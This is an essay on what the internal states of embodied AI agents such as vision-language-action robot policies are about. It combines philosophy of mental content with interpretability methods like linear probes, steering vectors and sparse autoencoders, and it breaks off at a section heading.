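# What the Internal States of Embodied AI Agents Are About

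## What it means for a robot's internal state to be about something

An embodied agent is a system, physical or simulated, whose actions change what it senses next. A simple example is a robot arm controlled by a neural network. Researchers have begun to identify patterns of activity inside such networks and give them names like "bowl grasped" and "arm going down next". Naming a pattern this way amounts to claiming that it is about something, roughly as a pin on a map is about a town. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades over what could make such a claim true of a brain, and they disagree about robots too.

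Suppose a robot arm is clearing a table, and one feature in its network (a direction or unit in the activations that researchers treat as a single variable) becomes active whenever the gripper nears a red mug. The obvious label for the feature is "mug", but "this spot on the table" fits just as well because the mug stood in the same place in every recording, and "close the gripper now" fits too because the gripper always closed when it got there.

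The choice of label matters when something goes wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) consider a gripper that closes short of a bowl. An onlooker cannot tell whether the policy (the learned function from what the robot senses and is told to what it does) misjudged where the bowl was or issued the closing command too early. Their method finds one feature labelled "gripper near the bowl" and another labelled "gripper closing next". If the closing feature is active while the nearness feature is inactive, they diagnose an early decision. That diagnosis depends on both labels being accurate. For OpenVLA, one of the policies they tested, the diagnosed type of failure matched the simulator's record in only 15 of 48 cases. They attribute the mismatches to the short list of task phases available as labels.

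### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers call the thing that represents the vehicle, and what it is about the content. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the terrain is the content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that people who study the insides of networks use "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues treat features at one point as parts of the network connected by weights, and at another as things in the picture, such as a dog's head. This mistake is easy to make and does some harm, because a researcher who has found a vehicle may think they have also found its content. In the mug case, the vehicle has already been found and only its content is in dispute.

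Unlike a mere trace, content can be wrong. Suppose the feature also becomes active near a red bowl. The robot has made a mistake if the feature's content is "mug", but not if its content is whatever activates it, because then the content was "mug or red bowl" all along. On the second view, no state of any system ever misrepresents anything, since anything that triggers a state is part of what the state is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A theory of content must specify which activations are errors, and theories differ mostly on where that standard comes from. A popular answer is the function that training or evolution gave the state.

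The three candidate labels also differ in how they can go wrong. "Mug" and "this spot" are descriptions, which are wrong when they don't match the world. "Close the gripper now" is closer to an order, which can be bad or go unexecuted but can't be false. Williams and colleagues point out that believing a house is on fire is a different state from intending to bring that about, even though both involve the same proposition. Ahmed and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their list of names, where some describe how things are now (the gripper is holding the bowl) and others describe what the policy is about to do (close the gripper).

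### Why correlation leaves several readings open

Ahmed and colleagues score a name by its precision, the share of the feature's firings at which the named fact holds, and its recall, the share of the fact's occurrences during which the feature fires. In the mug recordings, the three candidate facts hold on the same frames, so all three names get the same precision and recall, and more recordings of the same kind would not separate them.

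New scenes can pull the candidates apart:

| Test scene | If "mug" | If "this spot" | If "close now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in a new place, arm grasps it there | active | silent | active |
| Mug gone, arm passes the old spot with the gripper open | silent | active | silent |
| Mug in the old spot, instruction to nudge it with an open gripper | active | active | silent |

This is a real advance, and much of the experimental work on robot policies consists of finding scenes like these, but it doesn't fully settle what the feature stands for. Suppose the feature is active in the second scene, above an empty patch of table. That seems to favor "this spot", but a defender of "mug" can reply that the feature still stands for the mug and is simply in error, since a state with content must be able to be wrong. The reply becomes less plausible as such cases accumulate, and a full pattern of results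 can make it very hard to defend. Still, deciding whether the label is wrong or the state is mistaken requires a rule about which activations count as errors, and the record of activations doesn't contain one.

### One control cycle of a robot policy

The labels are correlated because of how these robots work. Most of the policies whose internal states researchers now study are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a pretrained vision-language model and turn images and an instruction into robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence in enough detail to follow one full cycle.

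Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply images, each with up to six earlier frames. Sensors supply the joint positions. A text prompt gives the task ("peel vegetables"), the current step ("pick up the peeler") and settings such as speed, and it may come with generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A backbone of about 4 billion parameters, which started out as the vision-language model Gemma 3, turns all this into activations. The action expert, a separate network of 860 million parameters, uses those activations to generate a chunk of 50 future movement commands, which it refines from random noise in five passes. The robot executes 15 or 25 of the 50 before moving on to a new chunk. At 50 commands a second, the rate on most of the company's robots, it starts a new chunk every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. By then the arm has moved and the mug may have tipped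 over, so the cameras supply different images for the next chunk.

In a network that turns images into movements, a feature that varies with what is in view will usually also vary with what the arm is about to do. The policy's own behaviour produces part of the correlation that a researcher measures, because the mug fills the wrist camera's image as the arm approaches it. Training data adds further correlations. Ai and colleagues report that when a robot has always done one thing in a given scene, a model trained on those data will often do the same thing there regardless of the instruction. They tested π0.7 by asking for the reverse, with dishes going in the trash and trash in the bin for dishes, and it did significantly better than its predecessors. In a policy that often repeats the trained behaviour regardless of the instruction, a feature that seems to track the word "mug" in the prompt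 might be tracking a familiar kitchen.

π0.7 dates from April 2026 and is no longer the newest model of its kind. In Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), dated 13 October, the company offered customers its latest models, which it did not name, through a hosted interface. The startup Generalist opened a similar waiting list on the same day, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*. On 10 November Google DeepMind followed with what Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable VLA. It pairs a model that plans from instructions and camera video with one that generates the movement commands, and it runs on cloud servers for selected partners, as UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* relates from a report by Ars Technica. Someone who sends in pictures and gets back a list of actions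 has no activations to inspect. Outside researchers therefore work on models that anyone can download, such as the three that Ahmed and colleagues used (OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA), and nobody has shown how far findings on those carry over to the closed ones.

### Information, usability and use

People often mean different things when they say that a network "represents" a mug. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort these meanings into three levels. They insist that the levels are not a ranking; each suits a different kind of research.

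At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on in a non-accidental way. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents excitement, and the mug feature represents the mug, the spot and the closing of the gripper all at once. Baker and colleagues give a parallel from the brain. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, so they represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, and Level 1 gives no reason to pick one over the others. Level 1 is easy to measure, but it cannot count any state as a misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of glasses whose prisms flip the image. A person who puts them on will at first reach to the left for a cup on the right, and it is natural to conclude that her visual system misrepresents where the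 cup is. Level 1 cannot capture this error, because her internal states depend on the scene exactly as closely as anyone else's, and an observer who knew about the glasses could work out the cup's true position from those states.

The robotic version would be a camera mounted upside down. The flipped image contains all the information in the upright one. A probe (a small model that predicts some property of the world from a network's activations) retrained after the flip might recover the mug's position accurately even while the arm reached the wrong way. How much of that information the inner layers would preserve is an empirical question, but a good probe score alone could not show that the arm was reaching to the right place.

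At Level 2, the information must also bear on the agent's goals and be in a format that some later stage could use. The retina's output contains the identity of every object in view, but in a form too tangled for a simple readout to extract. Further along the visual pathway, a weighted sum of activity is enough. Error also becomes possible at Level 2, because a representation can be judged against a task. For example, some brain activity that normally accompanies faces may also occur when a person looks at an electrical outlet, with its two slots and a hole. At Level 1, that activity represents "face or outlet". Once a researcher assumes that its task is to find other people, the response to the outlet is a mistake. But Baker and colleagues concede that nothing at Level 2 settles which task is the right one. For the mug feature, "pick up mugs" and "reach this point" are both good descriptions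 of what the robot was doing.

At Level 3, a state represents something only if the system uses it, so the test is to interfere with the state and see whether behaviour changes. When a robot hand grasps at empty air, the relevant state is the one whose effect would have been appropriate had an object been there. This level also gives a different description of the prism glasses case, in which the wearer's brain has the cup's correct position but goes wrong in the step from there to the reach. Baker and colleagues call this misuse. The same misplaced reach can therefore count as a bad representation or as the bad use of a good one, depending on where one draws the line between a state and what uses it.

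Evidence that a system uses an internal state does not settle what the state is about, either. Biologists have known for decades that one region of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether its states mean "frog food" or "small moving object". Ahmed and colleagues found an odder case in π0.5. Theyifentified a feature that they named for movement in the positive direction along one axis, based on when it fired. When they held it at a high value during runs, the share of steps in that direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 when they did the same to random features. The feature clearly affects what the policy does, but the effect is the opposite of what its name suggests. They defend the name by arguing that every direction in the network that predicts this decision shows the same inversion, so the feature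 does pick out the right quantity. Someone who infers content from downstream effects would more naturally name it for the opposite movement.

Level 3 also leaves out states that matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone learned by sound before knowing what it meant. This may be why not all researchers settle on it, even in private. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues found some who thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and none who reported the reverse.

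### Three things "fixed meaning" can mean

Disputes over whether a feature has a fixed meaning tend to go in circles because "fixed" covers three separate claims.

One of the three, and the most testable, is that the meaning stays the same across scenes and tasks. Ahmed and colleagues keep a name only if it still reaches a precision of 0.9 on runs that were not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, those runs include new starting positions and a new task, and some names pass. Researchers disagree about how typical such features are. Swann and colleagues, in earlier work that Ahmed and colleagues criticise, classed at most one feature in ten as general and the rest as tied to a narrow set of episodes. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, caution that a policy can succeed at its tasks without forming clean, transferable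 concepts.

Another claim is that a feature's meaning does not depend on its past. Two networks could have identical weights even if one was trained on mugs all over the table and the other was assembled by a freak accident. On this view, the same feature would mean the same thing in both. A more practical question is whether a feature keeps its meaning when engineers train the network further on new work. Baker and colleagues mention a patch of human cortex that may have evolved for faces and objects and now serves reading, which suggests that what the same tissue represents can change.

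The last claim is that a state's meaning is the same whoever interprets it. Baker and colleagues argue that recorded brain activity has different content for a security system that uses it only as a login signature, regardless of what the person was thinking. The meanings assigned to robot features may also depend on the interpreter. Ahmed and colleagues fix their list of possible names before they look at any activations. Two rounds of their analysis of OpenVLA, from different random starts, shared 81 to 83 per cent of the named features, which is reassuring about the procedure. But both rounds used the same list, and if a list includes "gripper near the bowl" but not "gripper at this spot", no feature can get the second name.

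A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might fire for mugs in every kitchen entirely because of its training.

### Where the theories part

Theories of content disagree on four questions that experiments can address. One is whether a signal has content if a researcher can read it but the policy never uses it. Suppose a probe finds the mug's position in a layer, but disturbing that layer doesn't change the arm's behaviour. On a Level 1 view the layer still represents the mug, while on a Level 3 view it represents nothing.

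A robot's internal state might be about the mug or about the spot where the mug sits. To test which, researchers can move the mug, or transplant activations from one run into another, and watch where the arm goes.

Engineers can also test this dependence on the past by varying what a network learns from and comparing the results, which nobody can do with the history of a species. Such experiments can show how far the training data, and any later training, change what a feature responds to.

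The remaining question is whose past it has to be. π0.7 learned from human demonstrations, videos of people doing chores, and recorded runs of earlier models, including failures. People and earlier models therefore did much of the sensing and acting that shaped it. Some philosophers hold that content comes from an agent's own interactions with the world. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the robot itself ever reached for a mug.

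## The view that content can be read from a network's features

Most researchers who study the insides of neural networks have no worked-out theory of content. In practice, they take a feature to be about mugs if it becomes active around mugs and if changing it changes what the network does about mugs in the way one would expect from the label. In Baker and colleagues' terms, this view requires both information (Level 1) and use (Level 3). Researchers using it have produced results that any better theory will have to explain, though a philosopher may find the view thin.

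The view rests on an empirical claim, the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) states it as the claim that the middle layers of a network often represent concepts as directions. In OpenVLA, a layer's activations at any moment are a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point h in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Suppose the concept "fast" corresponds to a direction in that space, given by an arrow v of length one. Multiplying v and h entry by entry and adding up the products gives a single number, v·h, which measures how strongly "fast" is present. Adding a positive multiple of v to h should make "fast" more present. A researcher who has found v by reading activations can therefore check it by changing them, and vice versa.

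The best evidence comes from language models, and Grindrod (2026), a critic of part of this programme, summarises it fairly in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting a small network's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude. When they pushed the activations in its direction, Claude talked only about the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. This would be hard to explain if "Golden Gate Bridge" were only a convenient label for the feature. But Grindrod adds that researchers have to raise a feature well above its usual level to get a noticeable effect, and that the model often produces nonsense when they do.

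### Linear probes

The simplest way to look for such a direction is to train a probe. A researcher records the activations h at many moments, notes at each one whether some statement about the world is true, and fits the weights W and b in

ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and each entry of ŷ is the estimated probability that one statement is true. The network itself stays frozen. The restriction to a weighted sum matters, because a more powerful probe could work out the mug's position for itself from tangled information that the policy has never untangled.

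Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, tested whether the states of objects and actions can be read from the hidden layers of OpenVLA, whose backbone is the language model Llama 2. They collected five successful runs of each of ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark for robot policies. In each task the arm picks up one of two black bowls and puts it on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its position ("between the plate and the ramekin"). At every step, detector functions labelled 224 statements about objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and 12 about the action, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the arm should move towards the plate", as true or false. The researchers then trained two probes on each of the 33 hidden layers, one for objects and one for actions, and tested them on runs left out of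 training.

Probe accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers and clearly lower only at the first. Lu and colleagues had expected early layers to be best for objects and later ones for actions, but found no such pattern. They attribute this to their data, which made probing easy at every layer. Apart from the two bowls, everything on the table stands in the same place in all ten tasks, and the destination is always the plate.

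Their accuracy figure has another weakness. They dropped statements that were true in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 99 per cent of frames, but did not balance the rest. If a statement is true in 3 per cent of frames, a probe that always outputs "false" is 97 per cent accurate without using the network's features.

A shuffled-label control guards against this. The researcher keeps the activations, reassigns the labels at random, and trains the same kind of probe. Shuffling breaks the link between activations and labels, so any remaining accuracy comes from the frequency of the labels or the flexibility of the probe. Lu and colleagues report no such control, but Jin and colleagues ran one on OpenVLA in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. Their probe used activations averaged over a whole run to predict whether the run had succeeded. On the same ten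 tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.976 (chance is 0.5), which fell to 0.498 with shuffled labels. They also trained a probe on task identity alone, which reached 0.550. This second control would have been especially useful for Lu and colleagues, because their probe could have predicted much of the table's layout just by identifying the task from the instruction.

Neither control can separate the mug from the spot, since shuffling breaks the link to both at once.

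Lu and colleagues also feed the output of two of their probes into a symbolic control system called DIARC. A display shows the resulting statements beside the camera picture so that users can check the policy's internal representation against the scene. If the display shows "bowl on plate" while the bowl is still in the drawer, the policy may have represented the scene incorrectly, or the probe may have decoded the policy's state incorrectly. Even a successful probe does not show that the policy uses the signal, and researchers have found signals that they can decode but cannot use for steering.

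### Reading directions as words

Häon and colleagues get their labels from the network's weights and need no recordings at all. Each layer of a transformer contains a feedforward part, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input x, while the vectors wᵢ, called value vectors, are fixed after training. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector that the network finally converts into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Applying that conversion to a single wᵢ shows which tokens score highest. For one value vector in a late layer of π0, another Physical Intelligence policy, the list begins with "tough", "strength" and "toughness", so the researchers call its theme "strong".

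This works even on a robot policy, which is a little surprising because the policy never outputs words. Robot training turns some rarely used tokens into codes for movements and trains the network to output only those. Häon and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from each layer of π0 and ten from each layer of the vision-language model it was built on. They counted a vector as patterned if at least four of its top 30 tokens had something in common. The proportion of patterned vectors was similar before and after robot training. Movement tokens appeared among the top tokens at every layer, most of all at the last, which counts against the view that understanding the task happens in early layers and planning the motion in late ones.

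Because these labels come from weights, they cannot be corrupted by the mug always standing in one place. But the words might be left over from pretraining and have no effect on the arm's movements. To test this, Häon and colleagues picked clusters of value vectors with a common theme and held their fᵢ constant during runs. In simulation, with OpenVLA, a "fast" cluster produced arm movements 27.73 per cent larger on average than a "slow" one. The results varied widely between settings. The largest difference was 148.54 per cent, and standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.091 to 1.419, so at the low end the difference was negligible or slightly reversed.

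The researchers also tested steering on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0-FAST, a version of π0, on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin to a basket. A third of the carries were low, a third medium and a third high, but the instruction was always "place penguin in basket", so the policy was trained on different heights without words for them. When the researchers raised six value vectors themed "low", the arm took the lowest paths of any condition over ten runs. Raising six random vectors changed little, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering. In a similar test with a toy seal, steering with "slow" gave the smallest commanded movements. The robot did not carry out these commands. It followed the unsteered ones while the researchers recorded what the steered network would have commanded at each step.

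Steering with the "high" and "fast" vectors gave about the same results as no steering. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's normal motion may already count as high and fast. That could be right, but one can say something similar after almost any failed prediction. Another possible explanation, based on their lists of tokens, is that some of the vectors don't specifically represent "high" or "fast". The top two tokens of one "low" vector are "low" and "high". Another "low" vector also lists "medium" and "high", one of the "high" vectors lists "low", and two of the six "fast" vectors are about risk. There is no particular reason to expect a vector for height in general to push the arm up.

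Jin and colleagues tried the method on a different robot running π0.5, with red and yellow chips on the table and the instruction "Approach the chips". Raising six vectors for red, or six for yellow, did not consistently draw the arm to that colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better, the reverse of what Häon and colleagues had found for height and speed. It may matter that π0-FAST writes its movements as tokens from the same vocabulary as the words, while π0.5 generates them with its action expert, which the backbone's features reach only indirectly. Häon and colleagues also warn that a vector aligned with "up" in one context may behave differently in another.

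### Sparse autoencoders

Each value vector belongs to a single neuron, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions, which causes some interference. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network meant to separate the overlapping concepts. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time.

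The variant that Jin and colleagues use works like this:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, computes a score for every entry in the dictionary. The top-k step keeps an average of k scores per moment, choosing the highest across a whole batch of moments, and sets the rest to zero. A complicated moment can therefore use more than k entries. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by the direction of its entry and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², with a small extra term that revives entries that have stopped activating. Training uses no labels such as "mug" or "gripper", and the entries are named afterwards.

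In a toy example, a layer has two neurons. The first tracks how near the gripper is to the mug, and the second tracks how far the gripper has closed. The dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the biases are zero, and k is 1. For activations h = (3.2, 3.8), the scores are 3.2, 3.8 and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 3.8 = 4.96. Because k is 1, the encoder keeps only the third score, and the decoder returns 4.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.976, 3.968). The squared error is 0.224² + 0.168² ≈ 0.078, about 0.3 per cent of the squared length of h.

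That is a good reconstruction, and a researcher looking at the recordings would probably name the third entry "grasping the mug". But an SAE with k = 2 could have reconstructed h exactly from "near the mug" and "gripper closing". The description therefore depends partly on k, which the researcher chose.

### When a near-perfect reconstruction fails

One way to check a dictionary is to measure how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces. As a further, stricter check, Jin and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction at every step of a rollout (one run of the policy in its environment) and counted how often the robot still finished its task. With its original activations, OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0 per cent of runs.

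| OpenVLA layer | Variance explained | Task success with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 31 | 99.5% | 34.8% |

At layer 16 the SAE reproduces 99.9 per cent of the variance, yet the robot never succeeds. Jin and colleagues trace the failure to the way OpenVLA outputs movements. Each action consists of seven tokens, and each token represents one of 256 bins, so a small error can lead to the wrong bin, and the mistakes build up from step to step. Most failed runs end with the arm almost still. The camera image then stops changing, so nothing prompts the policy to move again. π0.5, which generates continuous movements, maintained a success rate of at least 95 per cent at every layer Jin and colleagues tested.

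So the result partly reflects how fragile OpenVLA is. It should still worry anyone who hopes to read a policy's content from a dictionary. Variance explained weights each part of the activations by how much it varies, and the policy may depend heavily on a part that hardly varies. Either the missing thousandth of the variance contained something the policy needed, or the policy tolerates almost no disturbance at that layer. Variance explained doesn't show which is true, and if the policy did need something in that thousandth, a complete set of names for the dictionary would still leave out something essential.

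### Naming features when the output is motion

A researcher can name a feature in a language model by looking at the texts that activate it most or the words it makes more likely. A robot policy outputs motor commands, however, and a feature that favours, say, bin 131 for the third of a command's seven numbers has no obvious name. Testing a name is also harder, and each test takes a full run. When an edit changes a language model's next word, anyone can read the new word, but a change in a motor command may be noise, because the arm has to get many more steps right before an onlooker would recognise a grasp or a drop.

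Jin and colleagues first reduce each recorded path of the arm to a few keyframes, the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path. This gives about four to seven keyframes per run, mostly at moments that a person would also pick out, such as reaching the object or letting go of it. They then group similar keyframes from different runs of a task into events. A grasp and a release can happen at nearly the same place, so they compare the camera images, the state of the gripper and how far along the run is, as well as position. They keep an event only if it occurs in at least half of the task's runs. A vision-language model gives the OpenVLA events short descriptions for people to read, but these do not affect the scoring.

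Next, every feature gets a score for how well its activity fits the events. Within five steps either side of a keyframe, they compare the feature's activity with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. They subtract the average first, so a feature that is simply always active earns nothing. Finally they suppress the highest-scoring features one at a time, by adding to the activations the difference that the edit makes to the reconstruction:

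h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

Here zᵢ is the feature's current activation, dᵢ is its direction, and setting α = 0 removes the feature. Whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place, which avoids most of the problems in the table above.

At layer 31 of OpenVLA, removing one of the five best-scoring features lowered success by 19.2 percentage points on average. The drop was only 4.2 points when features were chosen by how active they were around events, and 4.5 when they were chosen by average activity over the whole task. Removing random features made no real difference. With one of the best-scoring features removed, a robot that normally put the cream cheese in the basket failed to find it, grasp it or place it. This is good evidence for the working view, because the scores came from the timing of activity alone and predicted which features the policy depended on.

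π0.5 gave a less flattering picture. In its backbone, removing any one of the features they tested changed average success by less than 5 points. In its action expert, removing almost any feature that scored well, by any of the three methods, brought success close to zero, so the event scores added nothing. Part of that collapse comes from suppressing a feature for the entire run. In a separate test on twelve tasks, success was 16.7 per cent when they did so, but 71.1 per cent when they suppressed the same features only in the last 30 steps.

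Jin and colleagues are careful not to claim that a feature that scores well on an event has that event as its content, and their other results suggest that a narrow label would often be wrong. Removing OpenVLA features lowered success by 17.8 points on the task whose event was used to select them and by 17.3 points on a different task. That fits a label like "grasping" much better than "grasping the bowl". The researchers could also adjust how π0.5 moved without making it fail. Amplifying one feature by half made it lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher than usual, with every trial still successful, and amplifying another made it lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher. But the second feature came from the random sample and was not selected by its event scores.

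They also compared the SAE with ways of finding directions that need less computation, using edits of equal size in the last layer of the action expert. Editing the SAE feature reduced success from 99.0 to 77.0 per cent. Editing a direction from principal component analysis, a century-old technique that finds the directions along which data vary most, reduced it to 79.5 per cent. The SAE feature had a slightly larger effect, but the gap is small for a method that supposedly finds the network's own concepts.

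### Two dictionaries for one network

An SAE starts training from random numbers. According to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different features. If a feature appears in one SAE's dictionary but not in another's, its name may describe the dictionary more than the network.

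Ghosh and colleagues measured how the amount of training data affects which features sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find in language models. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, pairing their features to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner and each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it, where 1 means the same direction. For one common type of SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2.2 per cent of features were recovered at 5 million tokens, and 28.9 per cent at 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data were still nearly as good at reconstruction, so two SAEs can perform similarly even when most of their features differ. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the SAE trained on less data responded to words about medical topics,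 especially cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The same thing happens in robot policies on a smaller scale. Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs from different random starts at each of two sites. At each site, any two SAEs shared between zero and two of their five top-scoring features. The effects of removing the top features were much more stable than the features themselves. In the action expert, removing them lowered success by 67.0 to 88.7 points, depending on the SAE. Most of the features that Ahmed and colleagues named did recur, but those had already passed a precision test, which may have filtered out unstable ones.

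Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Ghosh and colleagues summarise, offer a promising reply. The features that fail to recur across runs carry little of the information that matters for reconstruction or prediction. They also cluster in small subspaces, each spanned by a few directions, and these subspaces do recur. On this account, different runs yield the same subspaces but different axes within them. For example, a gripper's position above a table can be described by two numbers, measured either along left–right and near–far axes or along two diagonals. One SAE may use the first pair of axes and another the second, without either being wrong about the network.

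I find this a convincing answer to the charge that SAE features are noise, but it changes what the view claims.

The content now belongs to a subspace of several dimensions, so naming a single direction in it requires a further reason to prefer that direction. Movement commands have such a reason, because the policy outputs a separate number for each axis of motion, but the reason is less clear for "gripper near the bowl".

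Value vectors avoid the difficulty because they are part of the policy's own weights, so everyone who downloads π0 gets the same ones. But a single neuron may mix several concepts, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

### Whether a feature means anything on its own

Even if every run found the same dictionary, a holist would deny that each entry has a meaning on its own. Grindrod defends a view of this kind for language models, on which a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. On this view, "king" means the same in two networks to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. The rival view, which SAEs seem to support, is that the meaning of "king" is built from features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

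The obvious argument for the rival view is that SAEs rebuild activations by adding features together. Grindrod answers with an analogy in which every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be duplicates, so one could rebuild a lot of words from a shared stock. Words that share a strip have a pattern of ink in common, but one can't tell from that pattern what they mean.

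He then looks at actual features, which make poor building blocks. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, a feature for forms of "grow" contributes most, and the others add details of grammar and usage. Other features he sampled are for topics as specific as air conditioning systems or video compression standards. Training SAEs to use few features at once also produces odd ones. An SAE may learn "women's names other than Lily" because it already has a feature for "Lily". A larger one may replace "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" with combinations such as "red circle" and "blue square", much as the toy SAE above learned "grasping the mug". Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words and belong to the same web of relations.

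His argument is about language, and it is somewhat weaker when applied to robots. The training text gives a language model only words in relation to other words. A robot policy receives camera images and controls motors, so a researcher can move the mug and check whether the feature changes accordingly. The view he argues against also makes a stronger claim than the working view needs, since "gripper near the bowl" can be a correct name for a feature even if that feature is not a basic ingredient of anything.

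Some evidence suggests that a feature's role changes with the rest of the network's state, which would weaken the working view. Jin and colleagues found a feature in π0.5 that made the robot lift the bowl about 0.9 cm higher when they amplified it by 50% during the task "put the bowl on the stove". They then gave the robot an unrelated instruction, though it still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 runs. Amplifying the feature now lowered the average lift by 4.1 cm compared with leaving it alone, and did no better than amplifying random features. At best, "lift the bowl higher" describes what this feature does during one task.

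A defender of this view can reply that every cause needs the right circumstances. Pressing a car's accelerator doesn't move the car in neutral, but the pedal still has a function of its own. This defense works if a feature's effect depends on a few conditions that a researcher could list, such as the instruction and the phase of the task. It fails if the effect depends on so much of the network's state that no short name could be accurate. Testing one feature under two instructions is far too little to show which is the case.

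## The view that content comes from what a state was selected to do

A car's accelerator keeps its function in neutral because engineers put it there to make the car go. No engineer put a feature into π0.5 to make the arm lift bowls, so any function such a feature has must have another source. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, that source is the feature's history. On these theories, a state is about mugs if learning or evolution kept states of that kind because of something they did in connection with mugs. The state is in error if it becomes active when that connection fails.

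The notion of function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. In 1991 Karen Neander, one of the view's main defenders, defined an organ's function as whatever organs of that type did for an animal's ancestors that led natural selection to favour the genes behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, because the damage doesn't change what earlier glands did. Teleosemanticists use this difference between what an item does and what it is for to explain error.

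A robot policy has a history of training instead of an evolutionary history. The view may still apply to it, because most of the view's founders held that learning, as well as evolution, can give a state its function.

### States that learning recruits

Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of information. A state R indicates a condition C only if C actually holds and, given suitable background conditions,

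P(C | R) = 1

Nothing can indicate a falsehood in this sense, so indication alone cannot explain error. Dretske therefore identified a state's content with what it has the function of indicating, and he argued that conditioning can give a state such a function. Suppose an animal has an internal state that occurs only when there is food behind a door. Pushing the door when the state is present gets the animal food, so learning connects the state to the push. The state now controls a movement because of what it indicates. If it later occurs when there is no food behind the door, it misrepresents.

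Dretske illustrated a difficulty in his own proposal with marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which for them is also down, into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This seems to be an error only if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, because they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both the mud and the field direction, since the bacteria find the mud by following the field.

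Dretske's solution in 1986 was to require that an animal be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Such an animal has no fixed list of cues that its state could be about instead. A policy that recognises a mug only as a red patch in the wrist camera fails this requirement, as the bacteria do, and so, arguably, does any policy whose weights engineers have frozen, however many cues it uses. The requirement also seems to rule out error in any sensory system an animal is born with. Dretske later dropped it as a general condition, though he still held that the kind of content that explains behaviour requires learning.

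In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued that Dretske's attempt to link function to strict indication fails, but in ways that point to a better theory. Dretske's definition of indication requires a probability of one, which is a very demanding standard for a robot. A feature that only just reaches the precision Ahmed and colleagues require for a name indicates nothing by that definition.

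### The frog, the fly and the pellet

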